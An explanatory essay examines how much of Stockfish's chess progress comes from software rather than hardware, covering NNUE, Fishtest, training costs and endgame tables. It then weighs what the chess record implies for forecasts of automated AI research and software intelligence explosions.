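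Unequal memory has misled Stockfish's developers. In May 2024 they reversed a search change that had seemed to gain 12.0 ± 3.7 points in two tests with very long time controls. According to the commit message, posted in the forum thread *size of hash tables engines need at bullet time control*, the old version had played with 64 MB of memory and the new one with 512 MB.

### Did hardware make the software possible?

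The October 2025 argument between Christopher Whittington and syzygy began when Whittington accused syzygy of confusing better algorithms with "software progress made possible by having large amounts of memory available". syzygy replied that Stockfish before NNUE would run well on a 2005 computer. He had 2 GB of memory that year, and thought 512 MB would be more than enough for very fast games. The Fruit match supports him, since Stockfish won it with 8 MB.

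Whittington then proposed a harsher test in which Stockfish, without NNUE and with its tables limited to 64 KB of memory, would play programs written in C before 2005. He thought Stockfish would "probably" win, but attributed most of the progress to hardware. syzygy did not take this proposal seriously, because 64 KB was a limit of home computers from the early 1980s.

The measurements above suggest that Stockfish would still win the match. Going from 1 MB to 64 KB takes four more halvings. Even if each lowered its rating by 30 points, more than almost any halving did in the developers' tests, the total loss in 60-second games would be under 170 points. Stockfish's lead over Fruit at equal time is much larger, since it was still 151 points ahead with a thousandth of Fruit's time. However, this estimate covers only the hash table, and Stockfish's other tables, such as those it uses to decide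 which moves to try first, would also have to shrink.

Whittington's other argument is harder to test. syzygy is Ronald de Man, who created the Syzygy endgame tables, so Whittington asked him to imagine that someone has a table for positions with ten pieces, adds a lot of memory, and builds one for eleven. He asked whether that would be progress in hardware or software. syzygy accepted that hardware had "enabled" the software, both through the internet and by making it possible to play many fast games to evaluate changes.

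They were partly arguing about different things. syzygy meant what a finished program needs to run, while Whittington also meant what people needed to discover and build it. A match on an old computer can settle only the first question. In the same thread in November, John Kominek called the relationship between hardware and software a "causal loop" that nobody can fully unwind. His example was that Stockfish's developers use what is effectively a supercomputer to write a program for phones and laptops. He also thought that running the resulting program on older machines shows dramatic improvements in software, however they came about.

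A compute ratio measures only what the finished program needs. Whether to add the computing used to build the program depends on what the number is for, and the amount varies a lot with the kind of preparation.

### Opening books and endgame tables

Endgame tables now add almost nothing to Stockfish. Hippke put their value at about 50 Elo points, and the forum thread *Elo difference for a 5 or 6-men syzygy* (Ferdy and Corbit) contains the same figure for tables of up to five pieces, without a test to support it. The Stockfish developers measured much smaller gains. In their 10-second games, tables of up to six pieces added 14 to 17 points to every version from 6 to 11. The gain fell to 7 points in version 12, the first with NNUE, and to 2.7 ± 1.4 in version 15.

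Stockfish 17.1 gained 1.26 ± 1.46 points from six-piece tables on a very fast disk, over 50,000 games. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, Oster and colleagues, 2025), Oster first wondered whether the gain was so small because the unbalanced openings had decided most games too early for the tables to matter, then suggested that modern engines play endgames too well to need them. The gain was 1.77 ± 1.53 points over 38,184 games in another test, which kept the tables in memory to avoid disk delays. Uski and Mcgowan, in *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, disagreed about whether those tables covered six pieces or seven.

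For Stockfish 8, the version in Hippke's main experiments, 16 points in fast games equals about 9% more computing power. Leaving the tables out therefore hardly changes a ratio, though counting the computation used to generate them would change it greatly. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece tables on two machines, one with 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* gives their size as about 17 terabytes, far less than the older 140-terabyte set from Moscow.

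Opening books also store earlier computation, and they have grown too. When Stockfish 17 came out in September 2024, hundreds of processor cores had been running Stockfish for a year and a half to fill ChessDB, an online database with over 45 billion analysed positions. Even 200 cores would have done 300 core-years of work in that time. A program that consulted ChessDB during the opening would use that work without any of it counting against its clock. Hippke, whose matches used neither books nor tables, suspected that the influence of books had fallen as engines improved.

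An engine can also think during its opponent's turn, which uses computing time not counted on its own clock. Hippke estimated that this can give an engine about 50% more time and that it guesses the opponent's move correctly about 60% of the time, so the benefit is similar to a 30% longer time control. Most of the effect cancels if both engines do it.

### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers test nearly every change by playing games on volunteers' computers through a system called Fishtest. A developer submits a modified version, and a central server assigns the computers games between it and the current version. In most tests, each computer sends back results after every eight games, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest FAQ*.

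The server uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the change as results arrive, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the bounds for Stockfish's short games as 0 and 2 Elo points. After each batch, the server calculates how much more likely the results would be if the change were worth 2 points than if it were worth nothing. It accepts the change once the odds reach about 19 to 1 in favour, and rejects it at about 19 to 1 against. A change that passes then goes through a second test with longer games and bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 points. New neural networks must pass the same two tests, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains.

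Detecting such small gains takes a lot of computing. A short game occupies one core for about 30 seconds and a long one for about three minutes, so a test of 60,000 short games takes about 500 core-hours. A modern server core searches roughly 200 times as many nodes per second as a 90 MHz Pentium, so the same test, with the same number of nodes per game, would have taken one Pentium more than ten years.

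Fishtest lets developers find improvements that earlier programmers could not have told apart from luck. At the longer time control, a change that makes the program only 1% faster has nearly an 85% chance of passing, though nobody would notice it in a 100-game match. The gains are real and require no extra computing power from the user, but they came from human ideas combined with an amount of testing that no chess programmer had in 1995.

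### How NNUE works

NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials reversed. Programmers first developed it for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network takes over only the evaluation, and Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search to decide which positions to evaluate.

The original network's inputs are yes-or-no facts about the position. Each combines the square of a side's own king with the type, colour and square of one other piece, for example "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece that are not kings, there are 40,960 combinations. *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived page of the Chess Programming Wiki, gives a total of 41,024 for each side, which includes 64 inputs left over from the shogi version. At most 30 can be true at once, because a chessboard never has more than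 30 pieces besides the kings.

Every input has a list of 256 weights. To evaluate a position from one side's point of view, the engine adds up the lists of all the inputs that are true. The resulting 256 numbers are called the accumulator, and the engine keeps one accumulator for each side. It then feeds the 512 numbers from both accumulators through two layers of 32 neurons and a final output, which is the score. These last steps need about 17,400 multiplications.

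Adding up 30 lists for each side takes about 15,400 additions. But an ordinary move changes only one piece's square, so the engine can update the previous position's accumulator by subtracting the list for the old square and adding the list for the new one. That takes 1,024 additions and subtractions for both sides together. A capture takes 50% more, because a piece also disappears. If a king moves, all of that side's inputs change, and the engine has to rebuild that side's accumulator.

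In an August 2020 discussion on the TalkChess forum, syzygy found it remarkable that a 20 MB network only halved the engine's speed. Drost (2020), in *this will be the merge of a lifetime*, answered that the engine updates parts of the network incrementally. (The 20 MB figure is consistent with 41,024 lists of 256 weights, which take up 21 million bytes at two bytes per weight.) The developers later switched off incremental updates in a 2023 version to measure their value, which slowed the engine from 1.29 million to 0.70 million nodes per second and lowered its rating by 68 ± 10 points.

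The developers train the network on positions that an engine has already scored. In 2020 that engine was Stockfish itself, which scored millions of positions by searching them to a moderate depth. A training program then adjusts the weights until the network's immediate output is close to the result of the search, so the engine's own search can start from better scores. The trained networks play each other, and the most promising go to Fishtest.

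Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that NNUE led the hand-written evaluation by 92.8 ± 2.1 points in its first official test, which had 60,000 games with 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move. With eight threads and twice as much time, the lead was 89.5 points over 40,000 games. In a later tournament of 5-second games run by the developers, the released Stockfish 12 was 174 to 217 points ahead of version 11, depending on the openings. This was the largest gain between successive versions from 7 to 15.

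Both sides had equal time in the first test, so the 93 points already account for NNUE's slower search. Tests with an older Stockfish imply that doubling the time is worth about 130 points in such fast games. At that rate, NNUE reduced the time needed to reach a given strength by a factor of 1.6. Because it also halved the number of nodes searched per second, it reduced the number of nodes needed by a factor of 3.3. On a computer without vector instructions, the network would run even more slowly, and the saving in time could disappear.

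### Larger networks

Leela Chess Zero relies much more on its neural network than Stockfish does. The network was trained on millions of games that Leela played against itself, and Leela's search follows the moves its network rates highly instead of using alpha-beta. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Leela needed the computing power of a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament speed to reach a rating of 3000, about twice as much as Stockfish 8 needed. Hippke found that Leela lost more strength than Stockfish as computers got slower, and warned that the oldest machines might not be able to run a large network. These tests, from 2019 and 2020, used a version of Stockfish without a neural network and a Leela network that is now several years old. They show only that a large network was then a poor choice for a slow computer without a graphics processor.

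Google DeepMind went further in 2024 by removing the search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's evaluation of each legal move. The program played the move it rated highest and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. Its node count is very low, because it looks only at the 30 to 40 moves available in the current position, but each move takes a lot of arithmetic to evaluate. If each parameter takes part in only one multiplication per legal move, a single turn needs over 9 billion multiplications, as much arithmetic as about half a million evaluations by the first NNUE network.

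The program still depended on search, which Stockfish had done in advance to produce the training data. Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each of about 15 billion move evaluations, or 24 years of processor time in total. Later in 2024, Monroe and Chalmers, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched the program's strength with a thirtieth of the computation by representing the board in a way that suits the network better.

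Stockfish's own network has also grown. Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a source file from before the latest redesign, gives each side's accumulator 3,072 numbers instead of 256. Version 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation in 2024. In November 2025, the developers added inputs that encode which pieces threaten which others (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025).

| Release | Main changes to the network | Gain |
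|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 (March 2025) | None announced | Up to 20 points over version 17 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | Threat inputs, with training on over 100 billion positions scored by Leela | Up to 46 points over version 17 |
| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | Inputs for pairs of pawns, with training on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela | Up to 44 points over version 18 |

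Some of the gains came from improvements to the search rather than the networks. Stockfish's developers also reported that version 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware.

Some recent changes make engines stronger only with long thinking times, so they are adaptations to bigger computers. A network from August 2026 is a little slower than the one before it, but scores positions well enough to play better at very long time controls, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026).

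### Charging for training

To include the cost of training in a compute ratio, one can spread it over the games that the engine plays. Suppose that a new engine needs one second per move to match an old one that has 100 seconds. In a game of 40 moves they use 40 and 4,000 seconds, a ratio of 100. If training took K seconds and people play M games with the engine, the ratio becomes

G = 4,000 / (40 + K / M)

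The amount of computation, K, varies enormously. A network like the first one might use 100 million positions searched to depth 8. The last Stockfish without NNUE needed about 10,000 nodes to reach that depth from the starting position and searched 2.3 million nodes per second, so scoring all the positions would take about five days on one core. Stockfish 18's data includes 100 billion positions. At Leela's 40,000 evaluations per second, evaluating each one once would take 29 days. If Leela searched 800 nodes for each position, as it might during games against itself, scoring them all would take 63 years.

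| Games played with the engine | Ratio if K = 440,000 seconds | Ratio if K = 2.5 million seconds | Ratio if K = 2 billion seconds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.002 |
| 1 million | 99 | 94 | 2 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 100 | 95 |

In the case that requires the most computing, the new engine uses less in total than the old one only after about 500,000 games. These figures understate the new engine's computing because they count a second on a machine with graphics processors the same as a second on an ordinary core. They also leave out failed attempts and the computing used to fit the weights, although fitting is fairly quick. In 2021, Stockfish's developers could train a good network in a couple of hours on a graphics processor.

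For a free program with a huge number of users, the training computation per game is close to zero, and someone who wants to know how much computing power strong chess takes today can ignore it. It matters when asking what a team in 1995 could have achieved with modern ideas, because that team would have had to complete the training before it could play a game. Scoring the 100 million positions would have taken about four years on one 90 MHz Pentium, or three months on sixteen. A company might have managed that, though the resulting 20 MB network would not have fitted in the memory of most PCs of the time. No team in 1995 could have produced the data used to train Stockfish 19.

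Christiano wanted to answer this second question, so he preferred to leave out knowledge that the old engine's makers lacked the computing power to produce. Including it, he wrote, "could significantly overstate the returns of human R&D". The comparison with the 1995 champion uses Stockfish 8 because it has a hand-written evaluation and no neural network, and because Hippke had already measured how its strength changes with computing power. One commenter objected that the strongest engines now owe most of their strength to training, so an experiment without training would miss most of what Christiano wanted to learn. Christiano replied that he was interested in how research effort improves software in general, and doubted that neural networks follow entirely different rules.

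However, Stockfish 8 doesn't fully meet his condition, because its developers tested and tuned its hand-written evaluation on Fishtest. A single test of 60,000 short games takes 1.8 million core-seconds, about four times the estimate for scoring the first network's training positions. Part of the factor of 50 since 1995 therefore comes from computing that Fritz's programmers could not have bought. Repeating the comparison with a version from before Fishtest started in 2013, such as Stockfish 1.9.1, would show how much of the factor remains without it.

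## What can the chess record tell forecasters about AI?

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over most of the work of improving AI. Better AI software would then do more research, which would lead to still better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this loop could keep speeding up AI progress without more or faster computers.

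Each improvement would make the automated researchers more productive, which favours acceleration. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. To judge which effect is stronger, forecasters need to know how much faster software would improve if research effort rose sharply. They look for evidence in fields with good records of both software efficiency and research effort, and chess is one of the few.

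### The 2021 debate

The best-known forecast of AI timelines in the early 2020s was a report by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She used biological comparisons, including the human brain, to estimate how much computing power a transformative AI system would need, and then estimated when developers could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected her method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* and expected AI earlier.

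A participant in the December 2021 discussion below the essay pointed out that a fixed chess engine needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in Elo. If AI faces similar returns in the real world, the rapid fall in the price of computing doesn't prove that hardware is the main driver of progress.

Another participant objected that new algorithms don't work well on old hardware, which suggests that programmers mostly adapt software to the computers they have. The reply was that modern Stockfish beats historical engines on equal hardware, at least on any computer with enough memory to load it. The slow-hardware matches support this for versions without NNUE. But the person who replied also thought better software could reduce the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and the chess record shows no reduction close to that size.

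Christiano cited the factor of 50 for the 1995 championship as evidence about how suddenly AI could take off. Even a twenty-year lead in chess software would have reduced the computing power a team needed by no more than that factor, although he noted that the factor would be much larger in a comparison with Deep Blue. At Hyatt's pace of one hardware doubling every 1.5 years, computers take about eight and a half years to become 50 times faster.

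One reply used a formula to show why the level of play matters so much. Ignoring all constants, the commenter supposed that an engine's rating is

ln(ln C) + t

where C is computing power and t is time. If C grows as e^t, the rating rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term comes from hardware and shrinks, while the second comes from software and stays the same. Hardware therefore dominates before t = 1 and software afterwards.

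The formula also implies that the computing power an old engine needs is the new engine's requirement raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 1.5, the old engine needs a million nodes when the new one needs 10,000, a ratio of 100. When the new engine needs a million, the old one needs a billion, a ratio of 1,000. The commenter guessed the formula by looking at a graph, but any curve of this kind makes it unsafe to apply the factor of 50 to stronger play.

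Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with many correct predictions but considers its date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* repeats the criticism that this date may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. So the speed of software progress can make a large difference to a forecast, even if chess is a poor place to measure it.

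### Returns to research on Stockfish

The factor of 50 doesn't show how progress responds to research effort. Erdil and colleagues estimated this from Stockfish's development between 2013 and 2024, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, A. On the right, I is the research effort at that moment and θ is a constant. A positive β means that progress gets harder as the software improves. If λ is less than 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed of progress, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. In the long run, doubling the total research effort multiplies efficiency by roughly 2^r.

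Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why r = 1 is a threshold. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Research effort is then proportional to A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing I with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

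For A, Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's rating into computing power and found that it grew by 55% a year. For I, they used the number of tests Fishtest completed each day, which grew by 23% a year. They then searched for the parameter values that made the observed history most probable, allowing for sudden jumps like the one from NNUE in 2020.

The best fit was β = 0.476 ± 0.066 and λ = 0.392 ± 0.079, so r = 0.825 ± 0.15. The 95% range, 0.53 to 1.12, includes the threshold. The central estimate implies only a gentle slowdown. With automated research, each doubling of efficiency would reduce the growth rate by 6%, leaving it at 56% of its original level after ten doublings. Epoch AI called the result "weak evidence" against runaway growth.

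A common shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, which here gives 0.55 / 0.23, or about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut attributes all of Stockfish's progress to the growth in testing, but the engine would also have improved with a constant number of tests each day, in which case the shortcut would give an infinite r.

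The two methods agree only once effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time. At r = 0.825 and 23% annual growth in tests, efficiency would eventually grow by about 19% a year, so the fitted model predicts a marked slowdown from 55%. Later releases allow a rough check. Stockfish gained up to 90 Elo points between version 17 in September 2024 and version 19 in September 2026, or up to 37% growth a year by the same conversion. That fits a slowdown, but more frequent draws could also have reduced the measured gains.

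### How far to trust the estimate

The value of r depends heavily on the single constant that converts Elo into computing power. Suppose that a doubling of computing power is really worth half as many points as Erdil and colleagues assumed. Every rating gain then represents twice as many doublings, so each value of A becomes its square. The equation fits this new series equally well with the same λ and half the β, which doubles r. In general,

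r = 0.825 · 99 / s

where s is the number of Elo points per doubling. The threshold of 1 falls at about 82 points. The table applies this formula to values of s from the experiments described earlier.

| Basis for the conversion | Elo points per doubling | Returns to research, r |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small speed-ups in 10-second games | 146 | 0.56 |
| Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 | 126 | 0.65 |
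| Small speed-ups in 60-second games, used by Erdil and colleagues | 99 | 0.83 |
| Eightfold thinking time in self-play | 73 | 1.12 |
| Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17 in 60-second games | 41 | 2.0 |

The value they chose is defensible. Most of Stockfish's gains came in small steps, and a 20% time advantage helped version 17.1 about as much as it helped version 5. The bottom row covers only three years and uses unbalanced openings, which widen rating gaps. But just switching from 60-second to 10-second games lowers r from 0.83 to 0.56, and the published error of 0.15 excludes uncertainty about the conversion.

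The number of tests is also a crude measure of effort. A one-line change and a new neural network each count as one test, and a bad idea can fail after far fewer games than a good one needs to pass. The count leaves out the work of training networks and generating positions for them. If true effort grew at twice the rate of the test count, r would be half as large. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used other measures, such as the number of people working on leading engines or the number of researchers working on game-playing programs worldwide.

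Using tests as the measure creates a further problem for forecasts of automated research, because tests need computers and the scenario holds the number of computers fixed. Automated programmers could propose many more changes to Stockfish but could not test them all without more machines. Epoch AI recognises that experiments probably matter in AI too and that, if so, a model whose only input is thinking would exaggerate the chance of runaway growth.

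Progress could also affect effort, because developers may submit more tests when progress looks promising, as they might have after NNUE arrived. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes effort but has no other influence on progress. Erdil and colleagues could not find anything suitable.

They did find some evidence that testing affects progress. If it had no effect, adding test counts to the model would improve the fit this much by chance about 0.4% of the time. When fitted to the first 80% of the data, the model with test counts made the rest about 16 times as probable as the model without them did. Using the same methods, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity in the American economy as a whole.

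Forecasters still use the chess estimate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and Forethought's 2025 report both draw heavily on Epoch AI's work on returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists estimates of 0.83 for chess and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). The chess estimate has the narrowest range listed, but only because that range leaves out the uncertainty in converting Elo.

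Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by the growth in research staff, the same shortcut that gave the wrong answer for Stockfish. The error should be smaller here, because staff numbers at leading AI companies have more than doubled each year, and the two methods' results converge sooner when effort grows faster. AI progress accelerates in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

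### Progress in other fields

The closest parallel to Christiano's two tests comes from SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. In their "time leap challenge" of 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on twenty-year-old computers. They concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues inferred from this that the solvers' efficiency had doubled every two years, assuming that hardware had improved at that pace. Progress was much faster or slower on some kinds of formula.

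Linear programming, the search for the best plan under a set of linear constraints, improved more slowly. Erdil and colleagues cite a ninefold gain over twenty years from a 2022 study by Koch and others. In image classification, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, a landmark neural network from 2012, with 44 times less training computation. For language models, a 2024 study by Ho and others estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

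| Field | Period | Years for the required computing power to halve |
|---|---|---:|
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 |
| Chess, at the level of the 1995 champion | 1995–2016 | 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | about 2 (inferred) |
| Chess, Stockfish's own development | 2013–2024 | 1.6 |
| Image classification, training | 2012–2019 | 1.3 |
| Language models, training | 2012–2023 | 0.7 |

The AI figures in the table measure the computation needed to train a system, but the chess figures are closer to the computation needed to run a trained one. For image classifiers, the computation needed to run a model fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, according to Forethought, or by half about every 15 months. For language models, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates progress from the falling prices of models that anyone can download and run, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *The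 nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the result as a threefold gain each year, or a halving about every seven and a half months. By either comparison, AI software has recently improved faster than chess software.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the returns to research in four other fields, measuring effort by the number of researchers who published papers. The central estimates were 3.5 for SAT solvers, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.4 for computer vision and 1.1 for linear programming. All four exceed the threshold of 1, but each uses only one figure for efficiency growth, so the model's fit can't be checked. The high value for SAT solvers depends on the assumed two-year doubling of efficiency. Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight because its data are much better.

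### Do gains in AI also depend on scale?

AI researchers call a ratio of training compute a "compute-equivalent gain", the term used in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Experiments now suggest that this gain grows with scale, as compute ratios in chess often do, although most studies treated it as the same for small and large models.

Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from small language models one at a time and measured how much more training each model needed. Most features saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, saved a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

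Algorithmic gains look far larger for big models than for small ones. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3,360 since 2012. The Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7. For small training runs of 10^16 arithmetic operations, the total reduction could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years. Christiano found a similar pattern in the chess data, where hardware contributed more at the 1995 level and software contributed more at modern levels.

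The small-scale results were measured directly, but the large-scale ones are extrapolated. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the 2023 figure applies to runs of about 10^22. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the factor of 352. Extrapolating a 1990s chess engine to modern strength carries the same risk.

Current estimates of algorithmic progress in large language models vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, a co-author of the Stockfish study, gave a best guess that the training computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also gave a median of about tenfold, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the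 method as unreliable.

Much of the variation comes from the choice of capability level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate trend at each level, using the models that reached it with the least training. A weighted average of these trends gives the 60-fold figure in the title, almost four times the median of 16-fold.

Nearly all these estimates compare published models, because few people can afford to retrain an old model at modern scale. If companies with bigger computers also have better software, these comparisons can mislead in the same way as the regression of chess ratings on computing power. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that, because of this bias, the true growth rate could be as little as one-ninth of the 2024 study's estimate. Chess researchers can avoid the problem by running an old program on a new machine.

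Ho also suspects that better training data account for much of the progress. Developers often use a large model to produce data for a smaller one, and the usual accounts omit the large model's computation. Stockfish's newest networks likewise learn from positions that Leela has scored, and measuring Stockfish's computation during a game leaves out the computation Leela used to score them.

If many of AI's software gains appear only as training runs grow, automated researchers who cannot enlarge those runs would progress more slowly than the historical record suggests. For this reason, Ho now considers runaway progress on a fixed stock of computers less likely, though still possible. The chess record gives this view some support, since progress at the fixed 1995 level was less than half as fast as during Stockfish's own development. But the two rates cover different periods, and few programmers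 were trying to improve play on slow computers.

### Is chess a fair sample?

A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argued that chess is "far from the typical case" in AI and would reveal little about the field as a whole. Christiano had chosen chess for its long history and consistent measure of performance. The commenter replied that a long history implies slow progress, because a problem that goes from impossible to easy in one step never builds up decades of data. Some papers, the commenter said, had reduced the computing power needed for a problem by 20 orders of magnitude, and choosing a field for its steady record would exclude such breakthroughs.

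Christiano agreed that work on board games began early because there was an obvious simple way to start. But he knew of very few huge breakthroughs on problems people already cared about, and asked for examples. He thought chess differed from image classification mainly because chess has kept the same task and measure, while image researchers have moved on to harder tasks. In his view, this makes the chess data cleaner but doesn't make chess a worse analogy. He also described machine learning as a slow accumulation of little tricks, much like chess programming.

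His broader answer was that forecasters should study many fields. Someone who learns how progress went in several fields should predict progress in a new one better than someone who dismisses each as atypical. He said he would be happy to offer similar prizes for work on factoring large numbers or testing whether numbers are prime, and was especially interested in fields that had seen big breakthroughs.

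The evidence on speed only partly supports the commenter. Chess software improved more slowly than recent AI but faster than linear programming, and its pace was not unusually slow for software. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the families saw almost no gain in efficiency over several decades, even on very large problems. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year.

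The commenter's argument about steadiness is stronger. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of normal progress at the top of SSDF's list between 1984 and 2018. NNUE, the largest single advance in Stockfish's recent history, cut the thinking time needed for the same strength by a factor of about 1.6 in its first official test. In language models, by contrast, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gains, measured logarithmically, that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed at 2023 scale. Progress in Go would also have looked very different from progress in chess if older programs really could not reach KataGo's level even on large computing clusters.

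Better AI software can also make a system do things that no earlier system could do at any speed. The chess record leaves out this important part of AI progress because an engine has only one task. In Tadepalli's model, automated research accelerates only if AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do and also takes over the remaining research tasks quickly enough. The chess record is evidence about only the first condition.
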